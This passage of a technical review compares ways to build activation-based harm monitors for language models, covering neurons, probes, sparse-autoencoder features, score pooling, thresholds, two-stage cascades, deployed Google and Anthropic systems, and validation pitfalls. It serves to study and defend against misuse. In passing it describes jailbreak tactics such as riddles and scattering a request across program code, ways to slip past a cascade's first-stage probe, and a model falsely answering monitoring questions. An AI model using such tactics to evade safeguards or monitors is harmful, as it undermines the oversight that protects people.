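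The neurons that Shone and Dunlap picked by meaning, without labelled examples, generally beat both keyword search and similarity search, which looks for texts close in meaning to a query. They usually lost to trained classifiers, but those classifiers differed both in the signal they read and in having labelled examples to learn from. The losses are therefore good evidence that labels help, but weaker evidence that neurons are a poor signal for classifying harm. A classifier that read all the neurons in a layer and learned from the same labels might do about as well as a probe on the residual stream. The model computes its neurons from the residual stream, and each layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 3.5 times as many neurons as the residual stream has numbers, so the neurons probably retain most of what a probe could use.

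A builder who selects neurons without labels still needs data to set the threshold. Ordinary harmless traffic is enough to fix the false-positive rate, because the builder can set the threshold at the score that only 1% of harmless requests exceed. Estimating the detection rate still requires harmful examples.

### Do learned features do better?

Learned features are the main alternative to neurons for builders who want units that people can interpret. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest test of these features as classifiers, covering 113 yes-or-no tasks. Most of the tasks are unrelated to harm, such as recognizing front-page headlines, ungrammatical sentences and basketball players.

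For each task, the researchers ran the texts through Gemma-2-9B, took the activation vector at the last token of each text, and passed it through a sparse autoencoder. They then ranked each feature i by the difference between its averages on the two classes:

d_i = |average of feature i on "yes" texts − average on "no" texts|

They kept the top 16 or 128 features and fitted an L1-penalized logistic regression like the one above. They didn't try the same procedure on neurons, though it would work there too. For comparison, they trained five kinds of classifier, including ordinary logistic regression, on the whole activation vector.

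With so many methods and tasks, some feature classifiers were bound to score best by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore tested whether adding feature classifiers to the five ordinary methods improved results. For each task, they picked the method that did best on validation data and scored it on separate test data. With plenty of training examples, they picked a feature classifier for 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding them lowered average test performance slightly. Adding them didn't help on average with few examples or very unequal classes either. Feature classifiers also did worse than logistic regression when the researchers corrupted some labels or changed the kind of input.

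*Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) reports a more favourable result on data much closer to what a monitor would have to classify. Classifiers built on sparse autoencoder features beat probes on the raw activations at detecting harassment and violence. The activations came from a version of GPT-4o, and the data were 2,610 passages that experts at OpenAI had labelled for restricted content. Tillman and Mossing trained the autoencoder, which had about 512,000 features, on more than 140 billion tokens.

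The two studies' results conflict less than they seem to. Tillman and Mossing took each feature's highest value over all the tokens in a passage, but their raw-activation probe read only the last token. Kantamneni and colleagues also tried using the highest value, on 60 of their tasks. Feature classifiers had beaten the ordinary methods on 2.2% of tasks when they read only the last token, and won on 19.6% when they used the highest value over all tokens. When the researchers added a probe that learns which tokens to attend to to the ordinary methods, the feature classifiers won on 8.7%. Much of their advantage therefore seems to come from reading the whole text. Tillman and Mossing didn't test a probe of this kind, so the advantage they found may partly have the same cause.

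Both studies found that taking the highest value over tokens doesn't help with raw activations. This is expected, because a single coordinate of the residual stream usually has no meaning of its own. Neurons are more like learned features, because the model applies its nonlinear function to each one separately. Taking the highest value over tokens should therefore suit neurons as well, but neither study tested neurons.

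The number of features a detector needs depends on the category. Tillman and Mossing found that about 1,000 features worked best overall, but 10 were competitive for harassment when the detector was trained on all the data. If neurons behave similarly, a small group might be enough for a category with a recognizable vocabulary or tone, while a broad category such as cyberattacks would probably need more.

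Learned features also depend on settings that their builder chooses, whereas neurons need no such settings. *Safe-SAIL* (Weng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) trained several autoencoders on the open model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and described 1,758 features related to pornography, politics, violence or terror, including one for human trafficking. On the feed-forward output of one layer, an autoencoder that kept 200 features active per token yielded 1,160 safety features. One that kept 20 yielded 366, and one that kept 2,000 yielded none, although it reproduced the model's activations most accurately. A builder who relied on that accuracy, the usual measure of an autoencoder, could therefore end up with no useful safety features.

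*Safe-SAIL* catalogues features but does not test them as a monitor. Weng and colleagues looked for features that were active on a query about a sensitive concept but not on a rewritten version without it. Comparing against these rewrites is a better test than comparing against random text, but it does not give a false-positive rate on ordinary traffic. The descriptions of the features are also rough. When a model used them to predict where features would be active, its predictions correlated with the real activations at about 0.33 on average, even with the best of three describers.

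There is little direct evidence that learned features beat neurons. Kantamneni and colleagues cite earlier work on GPT-2 small, an old and small model, in which neurons separated geographic facts better than learned features did. The two performed about equally well in Arora and colleagues' grammar test. Neither result concerns harm, but together they give little reason to train an autoencoder just to get better inputs for a classifier.

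### Rules over several detectors

Broad harm categories cause trouble for any classifier, whichever internal signal it uses. A probe trained on phishing examples may learn to recognize emails about bank accounts, and then flag a bank's own security advice. In *GAVEL*, Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this by detecting smaller elements and using rules to combine them. The GAVEL system has 23 detectors for what they call cognitive elements, including making a threat, creating content, telling someone to click on something, and discussing tax.

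The phishing rule requires that the model is creating content and that at least one of three other elements is present: an instruction to click or enter something, an instruction to provide something, or personal information. The tax scam rule requires a threat and the topic of taxation. In most experiments, the elements could appear anywhere in the conversation, in any order. The operator can change a rule without retraining the detectors.

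To train GAVEL's detectors, the researchers collected short example sentences for each element and told the model to think about the element while revising them. They recorded activations as the model wrote, with 300 samples per element, and trained a small recurrent network to recognize the elements from attention outputs rather than neuron activations.

When Rozenfeld and colleagues used feed-forward outputs instead, the average detection rate was 82.3% rather than 95.5%. This result may not apply to neurons' own activations, which Arora and colleagues had found much more informative, unit by unit, than these mixed outputs. A trained network could undo some of the mixing, though, so the experiment would have to be repeated with individual neurons' activations to settle the question.

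For the main test, GPT-4.1 wrote conversations in nine categories of misuse, along with 500 harmless conversations per category on closely related subjects. The monitored model was Mistral-7B. The table compares GAVEL with a classifier that uses activations as input but learns each category as a whole, and with Llama Guard 4, which classifies the text. The detection rates are derived from the published balanced accuracy, which is the average of the detection rate and the share of harmless conversations that a monitor does not flag.

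| Monitor | Average AUROC | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAVEL | 0.99 | 92% | under 1% |
| Classifier for whole categories | 0.97 | 91% | 7% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.87 | 89% | 3% |

On average, GAVEL detected barely more misuse than the whole-category classifier, but it had fewer false positives. The difference in false positives was greatest for phishing, where the whole-category classifier caught about 99% of cases but flagged 35% of the harmless conversations. GAVEL caught about 94% of cases and flagged almost no harmless conversations. A higher threshold would have reduced the whole-category classifier's false positives, but its AUROC for phishing was only 0.89, so it would also have missed many more cases.

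The results on ordinary conversations were worse. GAVEL flagged 0.8% of conversations in DialogueSum and 8.8% in UltraChat, both public collections. If one conversation in a thousand were harmful, the higher rate would mean about 92 correct alarms and 8,800 false ones per 100,000 conversations. Oddly, ordinary chats caused more false alarms than conversations chosen to resemble misuse. This may be because an ordinary chat can trigger any of the nine rules, whereas the tests on related subjects may have applied one rule at a time.

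Some of the rules are also broad. The one for election propaganda requires only that the model is creating content and that the topic is electoral politics, so it would also match a neutral guide to registering to vote. People can spot this problem easily because the rules are readable, but they still have to fix the rules themselves.

GPT-4 did about as well as GAVEL on the same test conversations when the researchers told GPT-4 what to look for in each category. Reading activations was therefore not clearly more accurate when the harm was plain from the text. SC Media's *New AI security approach analyzes model internals* (2026), which covered GAVEL's presentation at the Black Hat security conference, describes GAVEL as still a research project.

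Rules like these could combine neurons instead of trained detectors. A builder might use separate groups of neurons for threats and taxation, each with its own threshold. This would make narrow neurons more useful, since a taxation neuron can't detect scams by itself. But each extra condition adds a threshold to set and another way to miss a harmful request, and neurons chosen without labels may not be accurate enough for a rule that requires several conditions.

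### Is harm a direction?

The weights of a linear probe define a direction, but good classification alone doesn't establish that the model represents harm as that direction. Hewitt warns researchers not to rely on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models represent concepts such as harm as directions.

It often comes with the assumptions that a concept is present more strongly when the activations lie further along its direction, and that adding two directions combines their concepts. Hewitt's four-task vector is a counterexample to the first, and the pairs of vectors with unrelated sums are counterexamples to the second.

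One objection is that Hewitt found these vectors by optimization, so they may be odd directions that a model never uses by itself. Hewitt replies that averages of activations and autoencoder features are no more natural, and asks critics to define "natural" precisely. That is a fair challenge, but the objection still matters somewhat for monitoring, because a monitor reads activations that real text produces, and these may never resemble the ones a steering experiment creates. However, an attacker who searches for unusual inputs could make the two more alike.

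Probes are still worth using despite Hewitt's warning, which allows that some concepts may be directions. A probe only needs harmful and harmless texts to fall on different sides of a boundary, which can happen even if the model also uses the direction for other things. The warning matters more when a builder uses a probe in ways that haven't been tested. For example, a request that scores 0.99 is not necessarily more dangerous than one that scores 0.8. Adding the scores for "malware" and "malicious intent" may also be a poor way to detect malicious requests for malware, so a builder would have to test the combined score.

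GAVEL's rules combine the detectors' decisions outside the model, so they avoid adding directions. The detectors learned each element in isolation, though, and the rules still depend on them working when several elements appear together. Rozenfeld and colleagues found more than one element on the same token in 54% of the misuse conversations they detected, which is some evidence that the detectors work in these cases.

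Hewitt's warning partly applies to neurons. A neuron adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the residual stream, so we can't assume that a larger activation represents more of the same concept in later layers. But a gated neuron multiplies two values computed from the residual stream, so it can be strongly active only when two conditions hold together. A linear probe on the residual stream can't compute such a product, although the model may already have computed something similar in an earlier layer.

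### When neurons are worth using

A builder with a few thousand labelled examples should probably start with a probe trained on whole activations. It takes little compute to train, and nobody has to decide which neurons matter. Anthropic's bioweapons work supports this choice, partly because learned features were considerably more complex to use. A separate text classifier is also a strong alternative. Tillman and Mossing report that a much smaller moderation model, fine-tuned on a larger and different dataset, matched or slightly beat their best methods for harassment and violence.

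The case for neurons is stronger when labels are scarce, for instance when a company adds a new category to its policy. Even then, a builder can ask a language model whether a passage belongs to the category, which Tillman and Mossing found to be a strong baseline without any labelled examples. They got better results by adding a question after the passage, such as whether it contains violence, and training a probe on the activations at the end of the question. Of the methods they compared, this one generally needed the fewest labelled examples.

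Asking the model a monitoring question means running it on extra text, while a neuron's activation is already available. Tillman and Mossing also note that a model might learn to give false answers when it recognizes such a question, especially if it is judging its own outputs, though they saw no sign of this in their experiments. A monitor that only reads activations during normal use asks no question that could trigger this behaviour. Ordinary probes share this advantage, but neurons can also work without labels.

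The other argument for neurons is that people can inspect them. Kantamneni and colleagues show why this is useful, though they used learned features rather than neurons. One feature distinguished ChatGPT's text from human text with an AUROC of 0.82. When the researchers looked at where it was active, they found mostly full stops and other punctuation. The ChatGPT texts in their dataset tended to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space, so the classifier had learned a quirk of the data. A harm monitor could make a similar mistake if, say, all its harmful examples were questions and its harmless ones were not.

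However, the researchers found that they could have discovered the same quirk with an ordinary probe. They ran the probe on 2.8 million tokens of other text, and the tokens with the highest scores were also mostly punctuation. Builders can therefore inspect a probe too, but this takes an extra step and gives one list of examples for the whole classifier. With neurons or features, they can examine each part separately and remove one that looks wrong.

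Automatic descriptions can mislead the person inspecting a feature. In the same study, a feature that identified places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989 had an automatic description about the names of researchers and scientific authors. A person who reads only the passages where a neuron is most active could also easily miss its rare uses, such as the occasional activity for tornadoes that Tigges and colleagues describe in a neuron for Colorado.

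Inspection also becomes less useful as the number of neurons grows. A person can read the top passages for ten neurons in an afternoon, but probably not for the 1,500 in Chen and colleagues' classifier, many of which would make little sense. inneratom-ai found that preserving a larger model's predictions takes more neurons per token, which suggests that inspection could get harder with scale, though recognizing one kind of harm may take a quite different number.

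In mixture-of-experts models, a neuron can also look more specific than it is. inneratom-ai found in two such models that much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which had already sorted the tokens among the experts. If a monitor reads a neuron in one expert and the router sends a harmful token to a different one, the monitor gets no activation from that neuron. It may therefore need to read similar neurons in several experts.

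Neurons and trained probes can be used together. A builder could use a probe to flag harmful inputs, then check which neurons were most active on its false positives. If a neuron that responds to bank correspondence was often among them, the builder could add harmless banking emails to the probe's training data.

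## How does a signal on each token become an alarm in a deployed system?

A neuron or a probe gives a score on every token, but an operator must make one decision about a whole request or conversation. The monitor pools the token scores into a single number and raises an alarm if that number crosses a threshold. The system can then refuse to answer, pass the conversation to a stronger classifier, or queue it for human review. Refusing requires a much lower false-positive rate than the other two options.

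Google and Anthropic have described deployed systems of this kind, and both use probes that read whole activation vectors, not individual neurons. The pooling formulas below work for either kind of signal, but the error rates are for probes and may not hold for neurons.

### Pooling the token scores

Suppose a text has n tokens with scores s₁ to s_n. A monitor can pool them in several ways:

- Mean: (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_n)/n.
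- Exponential moving average (EMA): m_t = α·s_t + (1 − α)·m_(t−1), starting from m₀ = 0. The pooled score is the highest m_t.
- Maximum: the highest s_t.
- Attention-weighted average: Σ e^(q·y_t)·s_t / Σ e^(q·y_t), where y_t is a vector computed from the token's activations and q is a list of weights learned in training.
- Maximum of rolling means: the highest value of (s_(t−w+1) + … + s_t)/w, which is the average over w tokens in a row.

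If two adjacent tokens in a 20-token request score 1 and the rest score 0, the mean is 0.1. With α = 0.5, the moving average rises to 0.5 on the first of the two tokens and 0.75 on the second, then halves with each later token. The highest-scoring two-token window averages 1. The attention-weighted average depends on q. If q·y_t is 2 on the two high-scoring tokens and 0 elsewhere, each of them gets about 7.4 times the weight of each zero-scoring token, and the average is 0.45.

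The table adds a text with a single high-scoring token and a much longer text with two adjacent ones.

| Pooling | Two tokens in 20 | One token in 20 | Two tokens in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.002 |
| Peak moving average | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Maximum | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Attention-weighted average | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.015 |
| Best two-token window | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

A harmful sentence hidden in a long document barely raises the mean score. Attention weights help only if the harmful tokens get enough weight to outweigh all the others. The maximum doesn't shrink as the text gets longer, but any single token can cause a false alarm. If one harmless token in 100,000 scored above the threshold, independently of the others, a 1,000-token text would set off a false alarm about 1% of the time and a 100,000-token text about 63% of the time. The moving average and the rolling mean are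 compromises that respond to short runs of high scores and partly discount isolated ones.

The way token scores are pooled can greatly affect how well a probe performs. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, a 2025 Anthropic study, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained linear probes to recognize requests for help with biological weapons. Two of the probes had the same training and differed only in how they pooled scores in use. The one that used the moving average did at least as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model. The one that used the mean did worse than the smallest classifier they tried, which took about 0.6% as much compute to run as the monitored model.

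Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, combined two of the methods. Their probe takes an attention-weighted average within each window of ten tokens and uses the highest average. In the 20-token example, a plain average over ten tokens would reach only 0.2, but the attention weights above would raise this to 0.65. On requests related to cyberattacks, the probe had a weighted error (explained below) of 2.6%, compared with 6.2% for a mean-pooled linear probe, which missed far more jailbreaks and attacks in long texts. The better probe also passed each activation vector through a small neural network first, so the gap may not come from pooling alone.

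Another of their designs, MultiMax, computes several learned scores on each token, takes the highest value of each score over the whole text, and adds these values together. A weighted sum of neurons' highest activations has the same form, with a neuron in place of each learned score. One neuron can then peak where a request mentions malware and another where it asks for instructions. In a long document, though, the two peaks could be many pages apart and unrelated. Adding the neurons' activations on each token before taking the maximum avoids this, but it gives higher scores to requests that activate both neurons on the same token. Pooling over a window of a few dozen tokens might be a reasonable compromise.

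### Scoring an answer while the model writes it

Kramár and colleagues studied probes that read only the user's input. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) explains why Anthropic's newer system also reads the model's answer. Attackers had beaten the company's earlier classifiers by scattering a harmful question across the functions of a computer program, or by having the model answer in riddles. In one riddle, "winter's breath" stands for hydrochloric acid, so an answer about capturing it looks innocent to a classifier that hasn't seen the riddle. A classifier that reads the request and answer together has a better chance of detecting the attack.

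Classifying an answer while it is being generated complicates training, because each label covers a whole exchange. If two exchanges begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one later turns harmful, ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm throughout that paragraph.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues made two changes to avoid this. They averaged the probe's log-odds (the z in the logistic formula) over 16 tokens at a time, giving z̄_t at each position t. They then weighted the error at each position by

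weight_t = e^(z̄_t) / Σ e^(z̄)

where the sum runs over all positions in the exchange. If the average is −3 at one position and 3 at another, the first gets only about 0.25% of the weight. The harmless opening therefore hardly counts against the probe, while a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange counts heavily. This suits a system in which one alarm at any point stops the rest of the answer. The probe let through fewer attacks with both changes than with either one alone.

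A deployed system uses a moving average instead of the 16-token average because it then has to store only one number between tokens. Attention-weighted averages also take little computation to update. When a new token arrives with score s, the average A becomes A + β(s − A), where β is the new token's share of all the attention weight so far. Kramár and colleagues point out that the system can therefore discard each token's activations after using them.

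A monitor with only one neuron could use the smoothing but not the weighted training, because it has no weights to train. A weighted group of neurons could use both.

### Choosing a threshold

A threshold implies a judgement about how bad each kind of error is. Kramár and colleagues make this explicit by minimizing a weighted average of error rates over several datasets:

weighted error = Σ w_i·error_i / Σ w_i

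The weight w_i is 50 for flagging ordinary traffic, 5 for missing attacks and 2 for flagging hard negatives, such as a question about how a famous breach happened. Suppose there is one dataset of each kind. A high threshold flags 0.1% of ordinary traffic and 5% of hard negatives but misses 20% of attacks, so its weighted error is (50 × 0.1% + 5 × 20% + 2 × 5%)/57, or about 2.0%. A lower threshold misses only 10% of attacks but flags 2% of ordinary traffic and 15% of hard negatives, so its weighted error is about 3.2%. The operator would therefore choose the higher threshold, even though it misses twice as many attacks.

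When attacks are rare, these weights penalize a missed attack much more than a false alarm, even though one percentage point of false positives on ordinary traffic counts as much as ten points of misses. If one request in a thousand is an attack, 100,000 requests include 100 attacks. One point of false positives is then about 1,000 false alarms, and ten points of misses is 10 missed attacks, so the weights treat a missed attack as about 100 times as bad as a false alarm. The ratio would be higher if attacks were rarer.

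Kramár and colleagues raised the weight on missed attacks from 1 to 5 because too many attacks were getting through. For the probe design they selected, the change cut missed attacks on short requests from 16.7% to 8.6% and raised false positives on ordinary short requests from 0.2% to 0.7%. Their validation data contained no hard negatives, so the weight of 2 on hard negatives affected how they scored finished probes but not where they set the thresholds. An operator who wants to avoid annoying security professionals should include hard negatives in the data used to set thresholds.

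A simpler method is to fix one error rate and accept whatever the other turns out to be. In most of their comparisons, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues set each threshold so that the classifier flagged 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. For the first stage of a two-stage system, they instead chose a threshold that caught the vast majority of known attacks. With either method, the operator may have to set the threshold again after a model update changes the scores.

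### What monitoring costs

A large language model can check every conversation, but this is expensive. Using Claude 3.5 Haiku to check inputs to Claude 3.5 Sonnet adds about 25% to the cost of running the larger model, according to Cunningham, Peng and colleagues.

A probe adds almost no computation because the monitored model has already computed the activations. In a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per token in each layer, a linear probe that reads every layer needs one multiplication and one addition per activation, or about 377,000 operations per token. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues compare this with a separate classifier of 4 billion parameters, which needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

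Cunningham, Peng and colleagues also tested methods that use more compute than a plain probe but less than a separate large model. A "suffix" probe, which reads the activations at the end of an added question about biological weapons, performed about as well as the moving-average probe. One of Tillman and Mossing's probes used the same approach for other categories. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues also retrained only the last layer of the monitored model as a classifier, which did slightly better than a separate classifier with a 25% compute overhead.

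| Method | Extra compute, as a share of the monitored model's |
|---|---|
| Moving-average probe | 0.1% |
| Suffix probe | 3% |
| Retrained last layer | 4.25% |
| Separate classifiers | 0.6% to 25%, depending on size |

The figures for the moving-average probe and the retrained layer are illustrative, since the real ones depend on details of the model that Anthropic keeps confidential. A more important limitation of the performance results is that none of the attacks in the test data targeted the probe. About 4,000 were altered versions of a fixed set of dangerous questions, and about 2,500 came from people who were trying to beat other classifiers. An attacker who targeted the probe might do better.

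### Passing doubtful cases to a language model

Most traffic is plainly harmless, so an operator can save money by running a cheap probe on every request and an expensive language model only when the probe's score is inconclusive. Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds for this. The system treats a request as harmless if the probe's score is at or below the lower threshold, and as harmful if it is at or above the upper one. The language model decides the cases in between.

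To find good thresholds, Kramár and colleagues start with the language model deciding every validation request and sort the requests by probe score. They then hand requests over to the probe from both ends of the list, beginning with those that add the least error for each language-model call saved. The setting with the lowest error needs no randomness, but some intermediate budgets would require switching at random between two pairs of thresholds. They warn that this could help attackers, who could resend a request until it got through.

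Combining the paper's probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost. The share of requests passed to Flash is 8% in the paper's main results and about 3% in its appendix. The cost saving is clear, but the improvement in accuracy is uncertain because the error bars are wide and mostly overlap.

Adding a weaker classifier to a stronger one can work better than using the stronger one alone. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues also saw this and think it happens because the two make different mistakes. The probe screens out many harmless requests that the language model would have wrongly flagged, but few harmful ones that the model would have caught.

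Their two-stage system has only one threshold for the probe, and every request below it passes as harmless. They give its cost as

total cost = cost of first stage + f × cost of second stage

where f is the share of harmless requests that go to the second stage. If the probe costs 0.1% of the monitored model's compute, the second stage costs as much as the model itself and f is 5%, the total is 5.1%. In their tests, using the moving-average probe first cut costs more than tenfold without a significant loss of performance.

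The stronger model checks only what the probe flags. An attacker who can reliably keep the probe's score low can therefore get past the whole system, however good the stronger model is. Test results on old attacks can hide this weakness.

### What Google and Anthropic have deployed

Google has deployed probes to detect cyberattack requests in public versions of Gemini. Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed this deployment, but they don't give its refusal rate or say which probe design it uses. In their experiments, the probes read the whole residual stream at a layer halfway through Gemini 2.5 Flash. The training set had only 3,175 examples, including 1,928 short attacks.

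Anthropic has published more detail about its system for guarding Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe watches every exchange as the model writes. If its score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a classifier that Anthropic fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. The final score combines the log-odds from both:

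final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier

If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −3, the final score is −0.25, slightly on the harmless side of even odds. The probe's score therefore still affects the final score after the probe has escalated an exchange. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that the probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other, which probably explains why the combination works well. They picked the best weights on the same data they used to measure the result, so the measured gain may be slightly too high.

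From December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, Anthropic ran the system in a shadow deployment, where it scored real traffic without affecting users. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, which flagged about one in 110 of those exchanges for refusal, or 0.05% of all traffic.

The table compares the system with Anthropic's earlier designs. A serious jailbreak here is one that got detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions about such weapons.

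| System | Relative compute | Refusals of real traffic | Serious jailbreaks per 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 1.9 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% | 0.9 |
| Two stages, without a probe | 28% | 0.036% | 0.9 |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 0.5 |

The new system uses about one-fortieth as much compute as the single classifier and one-eighth as much as the earlier two-stage system. Its refusal rate is well below the 0.38% that Anthropic reported for its original classifiers in 2025, but slightly above the rates for the two designs just before it. The probe therefore mainly reduced compute rather than false positives.

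The evidence that the newer system is also harder to jailbreak is weaker than it looks in the table. Attackers found one serious jailbreak in about 198,000 attempts, compared with five in 569,000 for the earlier two-stage system. If the two systems were equally robust, 198,000 attempts would still produce one jailbreak or none about half the time. Matching the earlier system's robustness with an eighth of the compute would still be a substantial improvement.

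### Asking the model instead

In October 2026, Anthropic described a method that relies on Claude's own assessment of a conversation rather than on its activations. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) adds a short instruction after each of Claude's responses, prompting it to assess the conversation. Claude reports whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, with a one-sentence explanation. This takes little extra compute because the stored results for the conversation (the KV cache) are still in memory, so Claude doesn't have to read the conversation again.

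On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with the stronger classifier, so they don't reflect harmful conversations that both missed. A 1% false-positive rate would be far too high for refusing requests, but it is more tolerable when the output is a ranked list for further checks.

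The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), reports that Anthropic uses the method this way, grouping flags by customer each night and sending accounts with repeated high-priority flags to its safety team. The site also reports that self-assessment adds less than 2% to compute. When Anthropic tried using it to block requests immediately, attackers' success rate fell only from 79% to 54%, because they could see which wordings triggered a block and try others. Offline review doesn't give attackers this feedback, but it lets the first harmful answers through.

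Self-assessment depends much more on the model's general ability than a probe does. 凤凰网 reports that the detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate rose from about 16% for the smallest of four models to 96% for the largest. It also reports that detection of cyberattacks or fraud hardly fell when Anthropic left either category out of the training data. An ordinary probe trained on one category can't be given instructions about a new one.

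The disadvantage is that the model has to answer honestly, as it does with the monitoring questions that Tillman and Mossing tested. This is a bigger problem for catching the model's own misbehaviour than for catching misuse by customers, which the model has less reason to lie about. A suffix probe falls between the two methods, since it asks the model a question but reads the answer from its activations.

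Anthropic uses self-assessment alongside its other classifiers. Zhang and colleagues report that since June, self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed and has helped them improve the other classifiers.

### If the input were a few neurons

An operator could replace the probe in any of these systems with one neuron or a small group and keep the rest. The first difficulty would be scale. A probe's log-odds convert easily into a probability between 0 and 1, but a neuron's activation has no fixed upper limit. With α = 0.5, a single activation of 40 gives a peak moving average of 20, while a run of tokens at 5 can never exceed 5. The moving average would then favour isolated spikes, although it is meant to favour sustained activity. Capping activations at 5 would help, because the spike would score 2.5 and a run of six tokens at 5 would score about 4.9.

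A few neurons would probably make a poor first stage on their own. If they catch 60% of attacks and the second stage catches 95% of the attacks it receives, the whole system catches 57%. The operator could lower the first stage's threshold, but that would send more traffic to the second stage, which takes more compute to run. And if some kinds of attack don't activate the neurons, no practical threshold will catch them.

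Keeping the probe and also escalating an exchange when a neuron is strongly active might work better. If this sent an extra 1% of traffic to a classifier that uses 25% as much compute as the monitored model, total compute would rise by only 0.25%. The benefit would depend on whether the neurons detect attacks that the probe misses. They might not, because both rely on the same model's activations, and a disguised request that the model misinterprets could get past both.

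The choice of layers may matter too. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that their probe missed about 1.4% of attacks when it used every layer, and more when it used fewer. This suggests that choosing neurons from many layers could help, though they didn't test individual neurons.

Saving compute is not a good reason to switch to scoring ten neurons. Doing so takes about 20 operations per token instead of 377,000, but both figures are negligible next to the billions needed to run the model. The operator might also have to modify the software that runs the model, since it may not normally keep neurons' activations after using them.

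Neurons could be more useful to the people who review alarms. A monitor could show a reviewer that a malware neuron was active on one line of a file and a neuron for stolen passwords on another. A probe can show which tokens scored highest, but not which concept was responsible. Self-assessment gives a reason in plain English, but the reason may be wrong. A reviewer can be sure that a neuron was active, but still has to rely on a description of what it responds to.

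## How is a monitor validated, and what can the tests miss?

Before switching on a monitor, an operator wants to know how many attacks it will catch and how many harmless requests it will flag. Tests on stored examples usually overestimate how well the monitor will perform, because those examples resemble the ones used to build it. Almost all the evidence for this comes from probes that read whole activation vectors. The same tests can be used on monitors built from neurons, but the error rates may differ.

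A careful validation has five steps:

1. Test on held-out examples, which played no part in choosing neurons, fitting weights or setting the threshold.
2. Add hard negatives, such as a security course's explanation of a famous attack.
3. Leave out whole datasets. Build the monitor without any examples from one source, then test it on that source.
4. Fix the threshold on separate data before looking at any test results.
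5. Measure the detection rate and the false-positive rate at that threshold, using harmless requests that resemble ordinary traffic.

Validation can go wrong at the first step if test examples also appear in the training data. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, found this overlap in a published dataset for predicting whether a model will refuse a request, where 207 of the 969 test requests were also in the training data. Removing those requests lowered the probe's detection rate at one threshold only slightly, from 71.9% to 70.7%.

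### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. A monitor with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate catches 90 of the 100. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless requests, or 9,999. Only 90 of its 10,089 alarms, about 0.9%, are correct.

In general,

share of alarms that are correct = p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·f)

where p is the share of requests that are harmful, d is the detection rate and f is the false-positive rate. The same monitor would look excellent on a test with 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, where it would raise 90 correct alarms and one false one. For half its alarms to be correct on the real traffic, its false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009%.

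Whether 0.9% is acceptable depends on what happens after an alarm. For most services, refusing almost 10,000 harmless requests to stop 90 harmful ones wouldn't be worthwhile. But if each alarm only sends the request to a stronger classifier, the monitor escalates about 1% of traffic, less than the 5.5% that Anthropic's probe escalated in its shadow deployment.

### Harm or the usual wording of harm

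A probe can pass a test on held-out examples by learning how harmful requests in a dataset are usually phrased. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, looked for this in probes on seven open models. The probes read the last token's activation vector in the last layer, and their accuracy was above 98% on held-out prompts from the datasets they had trained on. But a naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, mostly scored above 95% on the same kind of test. The test was therefore too easy to rule out that the probes were only matching words, though this doesn't prove that they were.

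Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o rewrite prompts from AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, replacing the harmful parts with harmless ones but keeping the sentence structure. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A probe on Llama-3.1-8B that was trained to distinguish AdvBench prompts from ordinary instructions classified only 20.6% of the rewritten prompts as harmless. This rose to 96.0% when GPT-4o rephrased them to look less like AdvBench. Probes also flagged between 40% and 80% of the safe prompts in XSTest, which include questions such as how to kill a Python process.

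Hardly any of these probes' harmless training examples would have looked like AdvBench prompts, so the training did little to teach them the difference between form and content. The results therefore show that probes don't learn to recognize harm from such data, but leave open whether they could learn it from other data. The models do seem to contain the necessary information. When Wang and colleagues asked three of them whether prompts were safe, the models classified at least 96.5% correctly on every dataset.

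Neurons could have the same weakness. Some of those that *Tripwire* selects may respond to the style of HarmBench prompts. A neuron chosen from its description hasn't been fitted to any dataset, but it could still respond to the word "kill" in any context. Encouragingly, the single neuron that Kazemi and colleagues tested did well on XSTest.

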